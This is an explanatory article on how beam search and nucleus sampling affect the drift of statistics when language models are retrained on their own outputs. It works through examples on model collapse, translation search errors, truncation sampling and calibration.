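# Why beam search and nucleus sampling differ in stability when a language model is retrained on its own outputs

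## Decoding, retraining and the argument in outline

A language model assigns probabilities to texts, and a decoding rule uses those probabilities to produce a text. Two such rules are beam search, which looks for a text to which the model gives a high probability, and nucleus sampling, which draws a text at random from most of the model's distribution. The choice of rule also matters when the texts are later used as training data. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, repeatedly retrained a small language model on data that included its own earlier outputs, and repetition grew much more with beam search than with nucleus sampling. They attribute this to the difference between sampling from a distribution and picking its most probable text.

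### From probabilities to a text

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of a whole output then follows from the chain rule of probability. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ of $T$ tokens,

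$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

If an output has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, the output has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01. The probabilities of all possible outputs for one prompt make up the model's conditional distribution.

Training adjusts a language model to make the texts in its training data as probable as possible. A continuation that follows a certain kind of prompt 45% of the time in the data should end up with a probability near 0.45. As Aboulalaâ (2026) writes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, "There is no 'best' word supplied by the model", so choosing one is a separate decision. According to the survey by Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, most decoding rules either search for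 a highly probable output or sample from the model's distribution.

Suppose that only three tokens can follow the prompt "Tomorrow will be": "dry" with probability 0.6, "wet" with 0.3 and "windy" with 0.1. The mode, or argmax, is the most probable outcome, here "dry". A sample is an outcome drawn at random according to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares sampling to throwing an unaimed dart at a line of length 1 that is divided into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability. The piece for "dry" is the longest, but on average four darts in ten land on the other two.

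Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, so it writes "dry" every time. Pure sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Sampling with temperature first raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the tokens that were already more probable, and one above 1 evens out the differences.

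| Decoding rule | "dry" | "wet" | "windy" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Pure sampling (temperature 1) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

As the temperature approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

For outputs longer than one token, the mode can differ from the text that greedy decoding produces. Suppose that "dry" has probability 0.6 as the first token and "wet" has 0.3, and that their best continuations have probabilities 0.4 and 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with "dry" and produces a text of probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, but the mode starts with "wet" and has probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Finding the mode with certainty generally requires searching all possible outputs, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10<sup>94</sup> of them at a length of only 20. Beam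 search, the usual shortcut, keeps the *b* most probable partial texts at each step and returns the most probable finished one.

Random sampling hardly ever produces the most probable sequence when the text is long. If the most probable token had probability 0.6 at each of ten steps, pure sampling would pick it all ten times in about 6 runs out of 1,000. However, sampling also occasionally picks one of the thousands of very improbable tokens, and the model then has to continue from there. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling to address this problem. The method samples only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold *p*, such as 0.9.

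Aboulalaâ describes beam search as largely abandoned in conversational and creative systems by 2026, though well suited to translation and speech recognition, where the input largely determines the output. Providers now often fix the decoding rule. The maker of Kimi, a Chinese family of models, sets *p* at 0.95 for its K2.6 model and does not let users change it. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who had requested a temperature of 0.1 posted an error message showing that the model accepted only 1. Settings like these shape a good part of the machine-written text that reaches the web. The difference between sampling and seeking the mode still matters where beam search is no longer used, because greedy decoding and low temperatures also lean towards the mode.

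### The retraining loop

A retraining loop can form without anyone intending it. People publish what language models write, and developers collect text from the web, including those outputs, to train the next model. People then publish what the new model writes, and the cycle repeats.

Concern about training language models on their own outputs predates chatbots. Translation systems around 2010 learned from pairs of web pages that carried the same text in two languages, and some of those pages were themselves machine translations. *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction* (Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues, 2011), a paper mostly by Google researchers, reports that in one such collection, pages containing the code of translation plug-ins supplied 50.6% of the Tagalog-English material, 44.5% of the Hindi-English material and 41.9% of the Galician-English material. A system that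 learned from these pages would be "reinforcing the errors committed by earlier versions of the algorithm".

Their remedy was a watermark. A translation system ranks many candidate translations of a sentence, and several are usually about equally good. A secret function turns each candidate into a string of 0s and 1s, and the system selects a good candidate with many 1s. One sentence provides little evidence of the watermark. But over a whole document, ordinary text yields about as many 1s as 0s, so the company can use a clear surplus of 1s to recognize its own translations and leave those pages out of training. The researchers tested the method on translations from English into four languages.

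The loop has since grown well beyond translation. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages in August 2026 contained text that an AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The estimate is based on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use for training, and corrects for the errors of AI detectors. It doesn't measure the share of model outputs in any training set, because it counts pages that a person wrote and a model revised, and because developers filter what they collect. Still, it is hard to imagine a training set drawn from today's web that contains no machine-written text.

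In an accumulating loop, developers add the new outputs to all the data they already have. In a replacing loop, they train each generation on the new outputs alone. Experimenters often choose replacing because it keeps the amount of data constant, which makes the generations easy to compare. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that accumulating is closer to practice, pointing to the growth of training sets for Meta's Llama models from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first version to 15 trillion for the third. In their experiments with small language models, prediction error on held-out text rose from generation to generation only in the replacing loop.

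Retraining loops also differ in whether they add new human data each round. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) compared image generators trained only on synthetic images, on synthetic images plus a fixed set of real ones, and on synthetic images plus new real ones each round. The fixed set only delayed the decline, whereas enough new real images prevented it. This seems to conflict with the result of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who kept their original data but added no new human text. However, the two groups used different kinds of model and combined the data differently, so neither result refutes the other.

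A recent theorem supports the value of fresh data in a much simpler setting. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies a loop that accumulates data and repeatedly fits a bell curve to an unlabeled mixture of real and generated points. Any fixed share of real points in each round, however small, eventually brings the fitted curve back to the true one, although this can take very long with a small share. The generated points are plain samples from the fitted curve. If the loop fed back the most probable value instead, every generated point would equal the fitted curve's mean, and the curve would stay too narrow permanently.

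The weather example shows how the decoding rule and the type of loop interact. It starts with 1,000 human forecasts, of which 600 are "dry", 300 are "wet" and 100 are "windy". We assume the model learns these proportions exactly and then writes 1,000 forecasts of its own.

- With pure sampling, the new forecasts split in about the same way. The proportions in the training data stay where they were, apart from chance, whether the developers accumulate or replace.
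- With greedy decoding, all 1,000 new forecasts read "dry". A replacing loop loses the other two words at once. In an accumulating loop the share of "dry" in the data rises to 80% after one round and 87% after two, and it goes on towards 100%.
- With greedy decoding and 1,000 fresh human forecasts in every round, the share of "dry" reaches 73% after one round and never passes 80%.

Taori and Hashimoto studied an accumulating loop, in which each round adds *m* new human examples and *k* outputs of the latest model to the existing data, and the next model trains on all of it. The prompts always come from the same human source, so the model affects only the text that follows them. This is a simplification, since people who read model outputs may also begin to ask different questions.

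### What "stable" means

Stability, in this setting, concerns a statistic that the researcher chooses, such as the share of toxic texts or the average number of quotation marks per text. A loop is stable for that statistic if its value in the model's outputs stays near its value in the original human data. Taori and Hashimoto measure the distance between the two, which they call amplification. With $\phi$ for the statistic, amplification in round $t$ is

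$$\left|\, \mathbb{E}[\phi(\text{human text})] - \mathbb{E}[\phi(\text{outputs of model } t)] \,\right|,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average value. Because of the absolute value, a fall counts as much as a rise, and a model that grows less toxic than its human data also shows amplification. The same loop can be stable for one statistic and unstable for another. Nor does stability imply quality: a model can write nonsense with the right number of quotation marks.

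In everyday speech, a stable method might be one that gives the same answer to the same prompt. By that standard the ranking reverses, and beam search is more stable than nucleus sampling, which may answer differently each time. According to Columbia University's *Lec 10*, a lecture on text generation, a rule that aims for the most probable output returns the same response on every run, apart from small numerical differences on large servers. The two senses of stability also conflict, because human writers continue a prompt in different ways, and a method that always gives the same continuation misses that variety.

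In the weather example, the share of "dry" is 0.6 in the human forecasts and 1.0 in the greedy ones, an amplification of 0.4 from the first round on. It cannot grow because the share is already at its maximum. Amplification has more room to grow in longer texts, which contain many tokens, each with its own probabilities. A retrained model can come to favour a word that used to rank second at its position in the text.

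### The argument

Taori and Hashimoto's explanation of why beam search was the less stable method comes down to four premises:

1. Nucleus sampling approximates a draw from the model's conditional distribution, and beam search approximates the mode of that distribution.
2. If the model has learned the conditional distribution of its training data well, draws from the model preserve the statistics of those data.
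3. The most probable outputs need not preserve them, even when the model has learned the distribution perfectly.
4. The outputs of one round enter the training data of the next, so the next model learns whatever error they contain and can add its own.

Together these premises give sampling a guarantee that beam search lacks. Beam search can still avoid drift if the most probable output happens to have the right value of the statistic, because retraining on it then leaves that statistic unchanged. The guarantee for sampling depends on how well the model fits its data, and it applies to nucleus sampling only to the extent that cutting off the improbable tokens makes little difference.

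## How closely beam search finds the mode and nucleus sampling follows the model

The first premise is that beam search approximates the mode and nucleus sampling approximates a draw from the model. Taori and Hashimoto used ten beams and *p* = 0.9, and at such settings both approximations are loose. In one translation system, beam search with ten beams missed the mode for more than half of the sentences. Over 20 tokens, nucleus sampling can exclude texts that together make up most of the model's probability.

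### Beam search step by step

Suppose that every forecast has exactly two words after "Tomorrow will be", and that the model can produce only these six:

| First word | Second word | Probability of the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| dry (0.6) | again (0.40) | 0.24 |
| dry (0.6) | inland (0.35) | 0.21 |
| dry (0.6) | later (0.25) | 0.15 |
| wet (0.3) | again (0.90) | 0.27 |
| wet (0.3) | inland (0.10) | 0.03 |
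| windy (0.1) | again (1.00) | 0.10 |

Greedy decoding takes "dry" and then "again", which gives a text of probability 0.24. Beam search with *b* = 2 works as follows:

1. It extends the empty text by each possible first word and keeps the two most probable results, "dry" (0.6) and "wet" (0.3).
2. It extends both by every possible second word. Of the five resulting texts, it keeps "wet again" (0.27) and "dry again" (0.24).
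3. Both texts are finished, so it returns the more probable one. This is "wet again", the mode.

With ten beams and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, beam search compares up to 500,000 candidates at each step. A special end token marks a text as finished. It has a probability at every step, including the first, so an empty text is always a candidate.

A beam of two can also miss the mode, which researchers call a search error. Suppose three possible first words have probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and their most probable continuations have probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. The most probable text starts with the third word (0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225), but the search keeps only the first two words and returns a text with probability 0.20 (0.40 × 0.5).

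### What exact search found in translation

Counting search errors requires knowing the mode. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to compute it for translation models. Each further token multiplies the probability of a text by a number below 1, so a partial text becomes less probable as it grows. Their program starts with the beam search result as the best finished text so far. It then explores one continuation after another, abandoning a partial text once it is less probable than the best finished text. In the weather table, a program that has already found "wet again" (0.27) can abandon "windy" (0.1) without extending it.

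They applied the method to an English–German system on 2,169 news sentences. In the table below, BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Search | Search errors | Empty translations | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, 10 beams | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

The model's most probable translation was empty for about half of the sentences, and almost always for those longer than 40 tokens. Increasing the beam size from 10 to 100 reduced search errors only to 53.6%. With a larger and more carefully tuned system, the most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of the sentences.

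Even when Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out empty translations by requiring at least a quarter of the source sentence's length, many of the most probable translations were still less than half as long as the source. They then ran exact search with the length fixed to that of the beam search output, and could complete these runs for 48% of the sentences. On those sentences, exact search and beam search had the same BLEU score, 37.0. So beam search seems to come close to the most probable translation of a reasonable length, and the more probable translations it misses are mostly short.

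Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, explain how an empty text can be a model's most probable output even though no training example was empty. If the words of a 20-word translation have an average probability of 0.67, the whole translation has a probability of about 1 in 3,000, which is still above the empty translation's 1 in 7,600. But many developers use label smoothing, which trains the model to give the correct token a probability below 1. This lowers the average to 0.60 and the probability of the whole translation to 1 in 27,000, so the empty translation, now at 1 in 12,000, is more probable.

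The other cause is that sentences of all lengths share one end token, so the model gives some probability to ending at lengths that never appeared in training. When Shi and colleagues introduced a separate end token for each length, the share of empty German–English translations fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. Between Chinese and Japanese, where sentence length better predicts translation length, only 1% to 3% were empty even with the shared token. An empty mode therefore results from training choices, and a different model may have a sensible mode.

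Even a sensible mode may represent the model poorly. *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Eikema and Aziz, 2021) reports that translation models spread their probability almost evenly over many similar candidates. Small differences in probability then decide which candidate is the mode.

Wide beams cause a similar problem in open-ended writing. Holtzman and colleagues report that with 64 or more beams, two versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, tend to stop immediately after the prompt. Taori and Hashimoto used only ten beams, but they used a smaller version of GPT-2 and trained it further, so the threshold may differ.

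### Why missing the mode can help

More probable outputs are not always better, so widening the beam can reduce quality. In *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020) found that an English–French system's BLEU score fell from 36.42 with 5 beams to 36.30 with 10, 32.83 with 100 and 14.66 with 500. They argue that a narrow beam works well because the way it misses the mode improves quality.

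Their argument uses surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability. An improbable token has a high surprisal. Let $u_t$ be the surprisal of the chosen token at step $t$, and $u_t^{\min}$ that of the most probable token at the same step. Now look for the text that maximises

$$\log P(y \mid x) - \lambda \sum_t \left(u_t - u_t^{\min}\right)^2 .$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the solution is the mode. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the penalty excludes every choice except the most probable next token, so the solution is the text that greedy decoding produces. Extending the formula to sets of *b* texts yields beam search.

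This alone doesn't explain much, because one can write a penalty for departing from almost any search procedure. The more informative part is the link to a hypothesis from psycholinguistics that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence. An empty translation instead puts all its information in a single step. In the example from Shi and colleagues, that step has a surprisal of 9.4, whereas the 20-word translation averages 0.5 per word. Beam search rarely keeps such a step, because a partial text with one very improbable token drops out of the beam before later tokens can make up for it.

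Meister and colleagues tested the idea by directly penalising high or uneven surprisal, and BLEU stayed at about 36 even with 500 beams. This is good evidence for the idea in translation, where the input determines most of the content. In open-ended writing, beam search's tendency toward even surprisal seems to go too far. Holtzman and colleagues plotted token probabilities and found that they vary much more in human text than in text from beam search.

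A narrow beam doesn't remove the bias towards short texts either. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, compared the lengths of German–French translations. Human translations averaged 20.2 tokens, pure samples from the model 20.0, and the outputs of a five-beam search without length correction 19.1.

### Nucleus sampling step by step

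Nucleus sampling repeats three operations for every token:

1. Sort the vocabulary by probability.
2. Starting from the top, add tokens to a set $V_t$ until their total probability reaches *p*. Call the total actually reached $a_t$. It is at least *p*, and often larger, because the last token usually takes the sum past the threshold.
3. Set the probability of all other tokens to zero, divide the remaining probabilities by $a_t$ so that they add up to 1 again, and draw a token.

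For a token $v$ with probability $P(v)$ given everything before it, the new probability is

$$P'(v) = \begin{cases} P(v)/a_t & \text{if } v \in V_t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the weather example, the probabilities of the first words "dry" (0.6) and "wet" (0.3) add up to exactly 0.9, so nucleus sampling with *p* = 0.9 keeps only these two. Their probabilities rise to 0.67 and 0.33, and "windy" can no longer be chosen. With *p* = 0.95, all three words stay in the set and the step is identical to pure sampling.

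The number of tokens that nucleus sampling keeps depends on the context. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) report in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* that nucleus sampling with GPT-2 keeps more than ten thousand next words after "The". But when a document starts with "Donald", GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96. With *p* = 0.95, "Trump" reaches the threshold alone, so nucleus sampling excludes every other next word. In general, a token can have a probability of almost $1 - p$ and still be excluded.

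### Human text and machine text compared

Holtzman and colleagues tested each decoding rule by having GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) continue openings of up to 40 tokens from web documents it had not seen in training. For each comparison, they generated 5,000 passages of at most 200 tokens and compared them with human text. Perplexity in the table is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that GPT-2 itself assigned to the tokens. Self-BLEU measures how similar the passages are to one another, and the last column gives the share of passages that end in a repeated phrase.

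| Source of the text | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | Repetition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 12.38 | 0.31 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 0.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 beams | 1.48 | 0.44 | 28.94% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.28 | 0.22% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.35 | 0.66% |
| Nucleus sampling, *p* = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.32 | 0.36% |

Beam search produces tokens with an average probability of 0.68 (1/1.48), compared with 0.08 for human text. A better search could not close this gap, because it would find even more probable texts. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that human text is improbable by nature, since people avoid stating the obvious.

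Pure sampling errs in the opposite direction, producing text that is less probable than human text. If GPT-2 had learned the human distribution perfectly, the two would be about equally probable on average. Instead, its samples have a perplexity of 22.73, against 12.38 for human text. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together receive too much probability. Sampling one of these tokens can derail the rest of a passage.

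Even a very small tail matters in a long text. In *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters*, Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) consider a model that gives bad tokens a total probability of 0.001 at each step. Over 200 tokens, the chance of drawing at least one of them is $1 - 0.999^{200}$, or about 18%.

Nucleus sampling also scored highest in a test that combined human ratings with the model's probabilities, with 0.97 against 0.67 for pure sampling. However, the 0.97 is for a softened form of nucleus sampling. Truncated methods initially scored almost 0 because they give most tokens a probability of exactly zero, so the researchers mixed 10% of the model's original distribution back in for the published score.

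### Whether truncation brings outputs closer to human text

Departing from the model could be an improvement if it corrects one of the model's errors. Hewitt and colleagues argue this by describing the model as a mixture of the true human distribution, which makes up most of it, and a small share spread thinly over the whole vocabulary. Training pushes the model toward including this small share because the penalty for giving an observed token a probability near zero grows without limit. Truncation should then remove the small share and keep the human distribution.

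Under this description, the right amount of truncation depends on how large the added part is at each step, so a fixed *p* can't be right at every step. Suppose the added part makes up 5% of the model's probability and lies entirely on tokens that no human would write at that point. Cutting exactly that 5% recovers the human distribution. Cutting 10% also removes about 5.3% of the human distribution, and the result is slightly further from human text than the untouched model.

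The direct measurements conflict. In a 2023 paper, Meister and colleagues truncated the next-token probabilities of two small models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Stronger truncation moved the probabilities further from those of GPT-J, a much larger model, but generally closer to human text. The researchers had no clear explanation for the difference.

A likely reason is that a long passage occurs only once in the human test data, so the reference at each step puts all its probability on the one token that followed. The distance to this reference falls whenever that token becomes more probable, and greedy decoding would score very well. The shrinking distance is therefore weak evidence that truncated outputs are more like human text. GPT-J is also an imperfect reference, since it presumably has an unreliable tail of its own.

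Comparing whole texts avoids both problems. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, gave Llama-3.2-3B, a newer model from Meta, the prompts of 2,000 human texts from 11 domains. Lexical diversity below is the average number of words before a text starts to repeat its vocabulary noticeably.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Lexical diversity |
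| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 14.3 | 94.6 |
| Pure sampling | 38.1 | 121.4 |
| Nucleus sampling, *p* = 0.95 | 19.1 | 83.7 |
| Nucleus sampling, *p* = 0.9 | 10.4 | 69.8 |

Text sampled at *p* = 0.95 is closer to human text than purely sampled text is, in both perplexity and vocabulary. At *p* = 0.9, the value Taori and Hashimoto used, perplexity is still closer to the human value than under pure sampling, but the text is now too predictable, and its vocabulary differs from the human value by nearly as much as under pure sampling, but in the opposite direction. So the defence of truncation holds for a mild cut, and the unreliable tail was not just a flaw of GPT-2.

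### How far truncation departs from the model

The total variation distance between nucleus sampling and the model can be calculated exactly. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they assign to each outcome. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common.

If the tokens retained at a step have a total probability of $a$, the excluded tokens lose $1 - a$ in total and the retained tokens gain the same amount. The distance is half the sum of the absolute changes, which is $1 - a$. In the weather example, "dry" gains 0.067, "wet" gains 0.033 and "windy" loses 0.1, so the distance is 0.1.

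For a whole text, nucleus sampling gives probability zero to every text with an excluded token at any step. All other texts keep at least the probability that the model gives them, because renormalisation only raises it. The distance is therefore the total probability of the excluded texts, which is the chance that pure sampling would leave the retained sets at least once. With *p* = 0.9, the chance of staying inside is at least 0.9 at each step, and over 20 tokens at least $0.9^{20}$, or 0.12. The distance is at most

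$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88 .$$

The true value is usually lower, since many steps retain more probability than *p*. If every step retained 0.95, the value would be 0.64. For texts of several hundred tokens, it approaches 1 in either case.

This is a problem for the argument about stability, because Taori and Hashimoto derive the guarantee for sampling from a small total variation distance. If the model is within a distance of 0.05 of its training data, pure sampling can change the share of toxic texts by at most 5 percentage points. Adding another 0.88 to the distance raises that limit to 93 percentage points, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

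However, the distance describes the worst case over all possible statistics, and the cut hardly changes many of them. A text is excluded if it contains even one rare noun, but a text with a common noun in the same place can have the same punctuation. Suppose that a comma has a probability of 0.45 at 2 of the 20 steps and can't occur at the others. If the retained total is 0.9 at every step, nucleus sampling raises the 0.45 to 0.5. The average number of commas rises from 0.9 to 1.0, although the distance between the two distributions is 0.88. If commas were equally common among retained and excluded tokens, their average number would change only through indirect effects of the words around them.

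Nucleus sampling can greatly change a statistic that depends on rare tokens. In Holtzman and colleagues' experiment, it cut perplexity from 22.73 to 13.13, but the Zipf coefficient, which describes how quickly word frequencies fall from common to rare words, rose only from 0.93 to 0.95. When Eikema and Aziz estimated how well candidate translations agree, on average, with all the translations a model might produce, pure samples gave unbiased estimates, while nucleus samples and beam search lists gave biased ones.

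Truncation also changes the relative probabilities of the texts it keeps. For example, two retained texts might have different first tokens and model probabilities of 0.20 and 0.19. If the second step keeps all of the probability after the first text's opening token but only 0.9 of it after the other's, the 0.19 becomes 0.19/0.9 = 0.21 and the order reverses. Rescaling at the first step doesn't affect the order, because it raises both probabilities by the same factor. In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested an alternative that excludes the same texts but rescales all the others by one common factor, which preserves their order.

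This version has the same total variation distance from the model, but its texts were usually less similar to human writing, and they were shorter and more repetitive. This is probably because rescaling at every step raises a text's probability most where the model has many likely options, which favours long and varied texts, so here too some departure from the model's distribution improved the result.

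Beam search therefore only approximates the mode, nucleus sampling only approximates the model's distribution, and each deviates in the direction of the other. Beam search returns texts that are less probable than the mode and, in translation, usually longer. Nucleus sampling gives common tokens more weight than the model does, which moves it towards the mode. With *p* close to 0, it becomes greedy decoding. The two methods still differ widely at commonly used settings. Holtzman and colleagues measured a perplexity of 1.48 for beam search and 13.13 for nucleus sampling.

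## Calibration: which statistics survive sampling and which change under argmax

If a model has learned its training data perfectly, its samples have the same statistics as the data on average, but its most probable outputs may not. These two claims are the second and third premises of the argument about stability, and one round of training is enough to test them.

### Nurses and doctors

Taori and Hashimoto illustrate both premises with photographs of women who work in healthcare. Each woman is either a nurse or a doctor, but nothing in the pictures shows which. In the training data, two thirds of the pictures are labeled "nurse" and one third "doctor". The best a model can do is give every such picture a probability of 2/3 for "nurse" and 1/3 for "doctor".

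Argmax decoding labels every new picture "nurse", which raises the share of nurses from 67% to 100% even though the model's probabilities are exactly right. Sampling labels a random two thirds of the pictures "nurse", so the share stays near 67%, varying only by chance.

Argmax decoding is nevertheless more accurate than sampling. It is right whenever the woman is a nurse, which is 67% of the time. A sampled label is right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, or 56%. A developer who picks the decoding rule by accuracy will therefore pick argmax, which removes all the doctors.

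### The definition of consistent calibration

Taori and Hashimoto call a training procedure consistently calibrated if its models' outputs match the training data on a chosen statistic. Formally, a procedure $\mathcal{A}$ has this property with error $\delta$, for a statistic $\phi$, an input distribution $P(x)$ and $n$ training examples, if the following holds for every joint distribution $Q(x, y)$ whose inputs follow $P(x)$:

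$$\left|\, \mathbb{E}_{S \sim Q^n,\, f \sim \mathcal{A}(S)} \Big[ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim Q}[\phi(x, y)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[\phi(x, f(x))] \Big] \right| \le \delta .$$

- $x$ is an input, such as a picture or a prompt, and $y$ is an output, such as a label or a continuation. $Q$ gives the probability of each pair in the data.
- $S$ is a training set of $n$ pairs drawn independently from $Q$.
- $f$ is the system that $\mathcal{A}$ produces from $S$, and $f(x)$ is its output for $x$. The decoding rule is part of $f$, so the same trained network can be calibrated with sampling and miscalibrated with argmax.
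- $\phi$ is the statistic, for example 1 if the label is "nurse" and 0 otherwise. The first inner average is its value in the data, and the second is its value in the system's outputs.
- The outer average runs over possible training sets and over the randomness of training. A single model can therefore miss by more than $\delta$.

The condition covers every $Q$ because the outputs in the data change each round, while the inputs keep the same distribution. A procedure calibrated only for the original human data could fail as early as the second round.

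Nobody can check every possible $Q$, so Taori and Hashimoto measure the gap only for the first model. They note that this gap is a lower bound on the true $\delta$.

### Why sampling preserves statistics

For a given input, let $p(y)$ be the conditional distribution of the data and $q(y)$ that of the model, and suppose that the total variation distance between them is at most $\delta$. If $\phi$ always lies between 0 and 1, sampling from the model changes its average by

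$$\mathbb{E}_q[\phi] - \mathbb{E}_p[\phi] = \sum_y \phi(y)\,\big(q(y) - p(y)\big).$$

1. The outputs to which the model gives too much probability contribute positive terms. Since $\phi$ is at most 1, these terms add up to no more than the total surplus.
2. The outputs to which it gives too little contribute negative terms, which add up to no less than minus the total shortfall.
3. Both distributions sum to 1, so the surplus equals the shortfall, and each equals the total variation distance.

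The change therefore lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. Averaging over inputs can't make it larger, so the bound also holds for the whole dataset. For example, if the model gives "nurse" a probability of 0.70 instead of 0.67, sampling raises the share of nurses by 3 percentage points. The bound grows in proportion to the statistic's range. A text of 20 tokens can contain from 0 to 20 quotation marks, if each is one token, so their average number could change by up to $20\delta$.

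The proof requires a small distance between distributions over whole outputs, which good next-token probabilities don't ensure. If the model's next-token distribution is within 0.01 of the true one at every step, the distance can still reach $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or 0.18, for a text of 20 tokens, and 0.87 for 200 tokens.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared a model's average surprisal per token on human text with its average on text sampled from the model. The two would be equal if sampling preserved this statistic. As a passage went on, surprisal stayed level or fell slightly in human text but rose in sampled text, so the gap widened.

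Like Holtzman and colleagues, Cao and colleagues blame rare tokens that derail the text that follows. Scale helps little, because a larger training set also contains new rare items. In Cao and colleagues' tests of models with up to 72 billion parameters, the larger models were about as miscalibrated on ordinary prose as the smaller ones. One of their fitted trends implies that a tenfold reduction in the error would take 10<sup>10</sup> times as much data. Calibration improved faster on program code, which has fewer rare items.

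The second premise is mathematically true, but its condition is hard to meet for long texts. Taori and Hashimoto limited outputs to 20 tokens, which left little room for such errors to build up.

### What decides the size of the argmax error

No similar bound exists for argmax decoding. In the nurse example, the model's distance from the data is zero, but the outputs are still off by a third. A small error in the model can also reverse the outputs. If 51% of the labels read "nurse" and the model puts the probability at 49%, sampling changes the share by 2 points, while argmax changes the label on every picture from "nurse" to "doctor".

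For a feature with two possible values, the argmax error on one input is simply the probability of the less common value:

| Probability of the more common value | Its share in argmax outputs | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 0.49 |

Argmax decoding barely distorts the statistics when the input determines the value, and distorts them most when the two values are almost equally likely.

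Errors on different inputs can cancel. Suppose two kinds of picture are equally common, and "nurse" has a probability of 0.6 for one and 0.4 for the other. Argmax labels all of the first kind "nurse" and all of the second "doctor". The overall share of nurses is 50%, as in the data, although the share within each kind is off by 40 points. If the 0.4 rose to 0.51, argmax would label every picture "nurse" and the overall share would jump to 100%. The definition excludes such coincidences by requiring a small error for every joint distribution.

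Something similar happens with real photographs. The imSitu collection labels each picture with the activity and the people and objects involved. Women appear in 67% of its cooking pictures, but a classifier trained on the collection labelled 84% of them as showing women. Taori and Hashimoto looked at all activities in which women made up 60% to 80% of the people. Women's average share was 70% in the data and 90% in the first model's predictions. In activities with mostly men, the predictions shifted towards men, so an average over all activities would hide part of the error.

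With longer outputs, the error can exceed one half. In the weather table of the previous section, "dry" is the most probable first word, but the most probable text is "wet again". Argmax decoding therefore always writes "wet" first, although that word has a probability of only 0.3, so the error for it is 0.7. The most probable text need not have the most probable value of each feature, and empty translations are an extreme case of this.

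### Calibrated confidence is a different property

In most AI research, a model is called calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds for the meaning of whole answers. They sampled several answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence.

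Models trained only to predict text were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. Models that reasoned step by step first, or that had been further trained as assistants, were not reliably calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the good calibration to the training objective. If a model were 70% confident on some group of questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering the probability of its preferred answers would reduce its training loss. Training should remove such errors where the correction is easy to learn.

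The nurse model passes this test perfectly, since it gives "nurse" a probability of 67% and "nurse" is right 67% of the time. If each label is a single token, its next-token probabilities are perfect too. But its argmax outputs still contain no doctors. Calibration doesn't prevent this loss, though it helps a developer predict it, because a confidence of 67% means that argmax will replace a third of the true labels.

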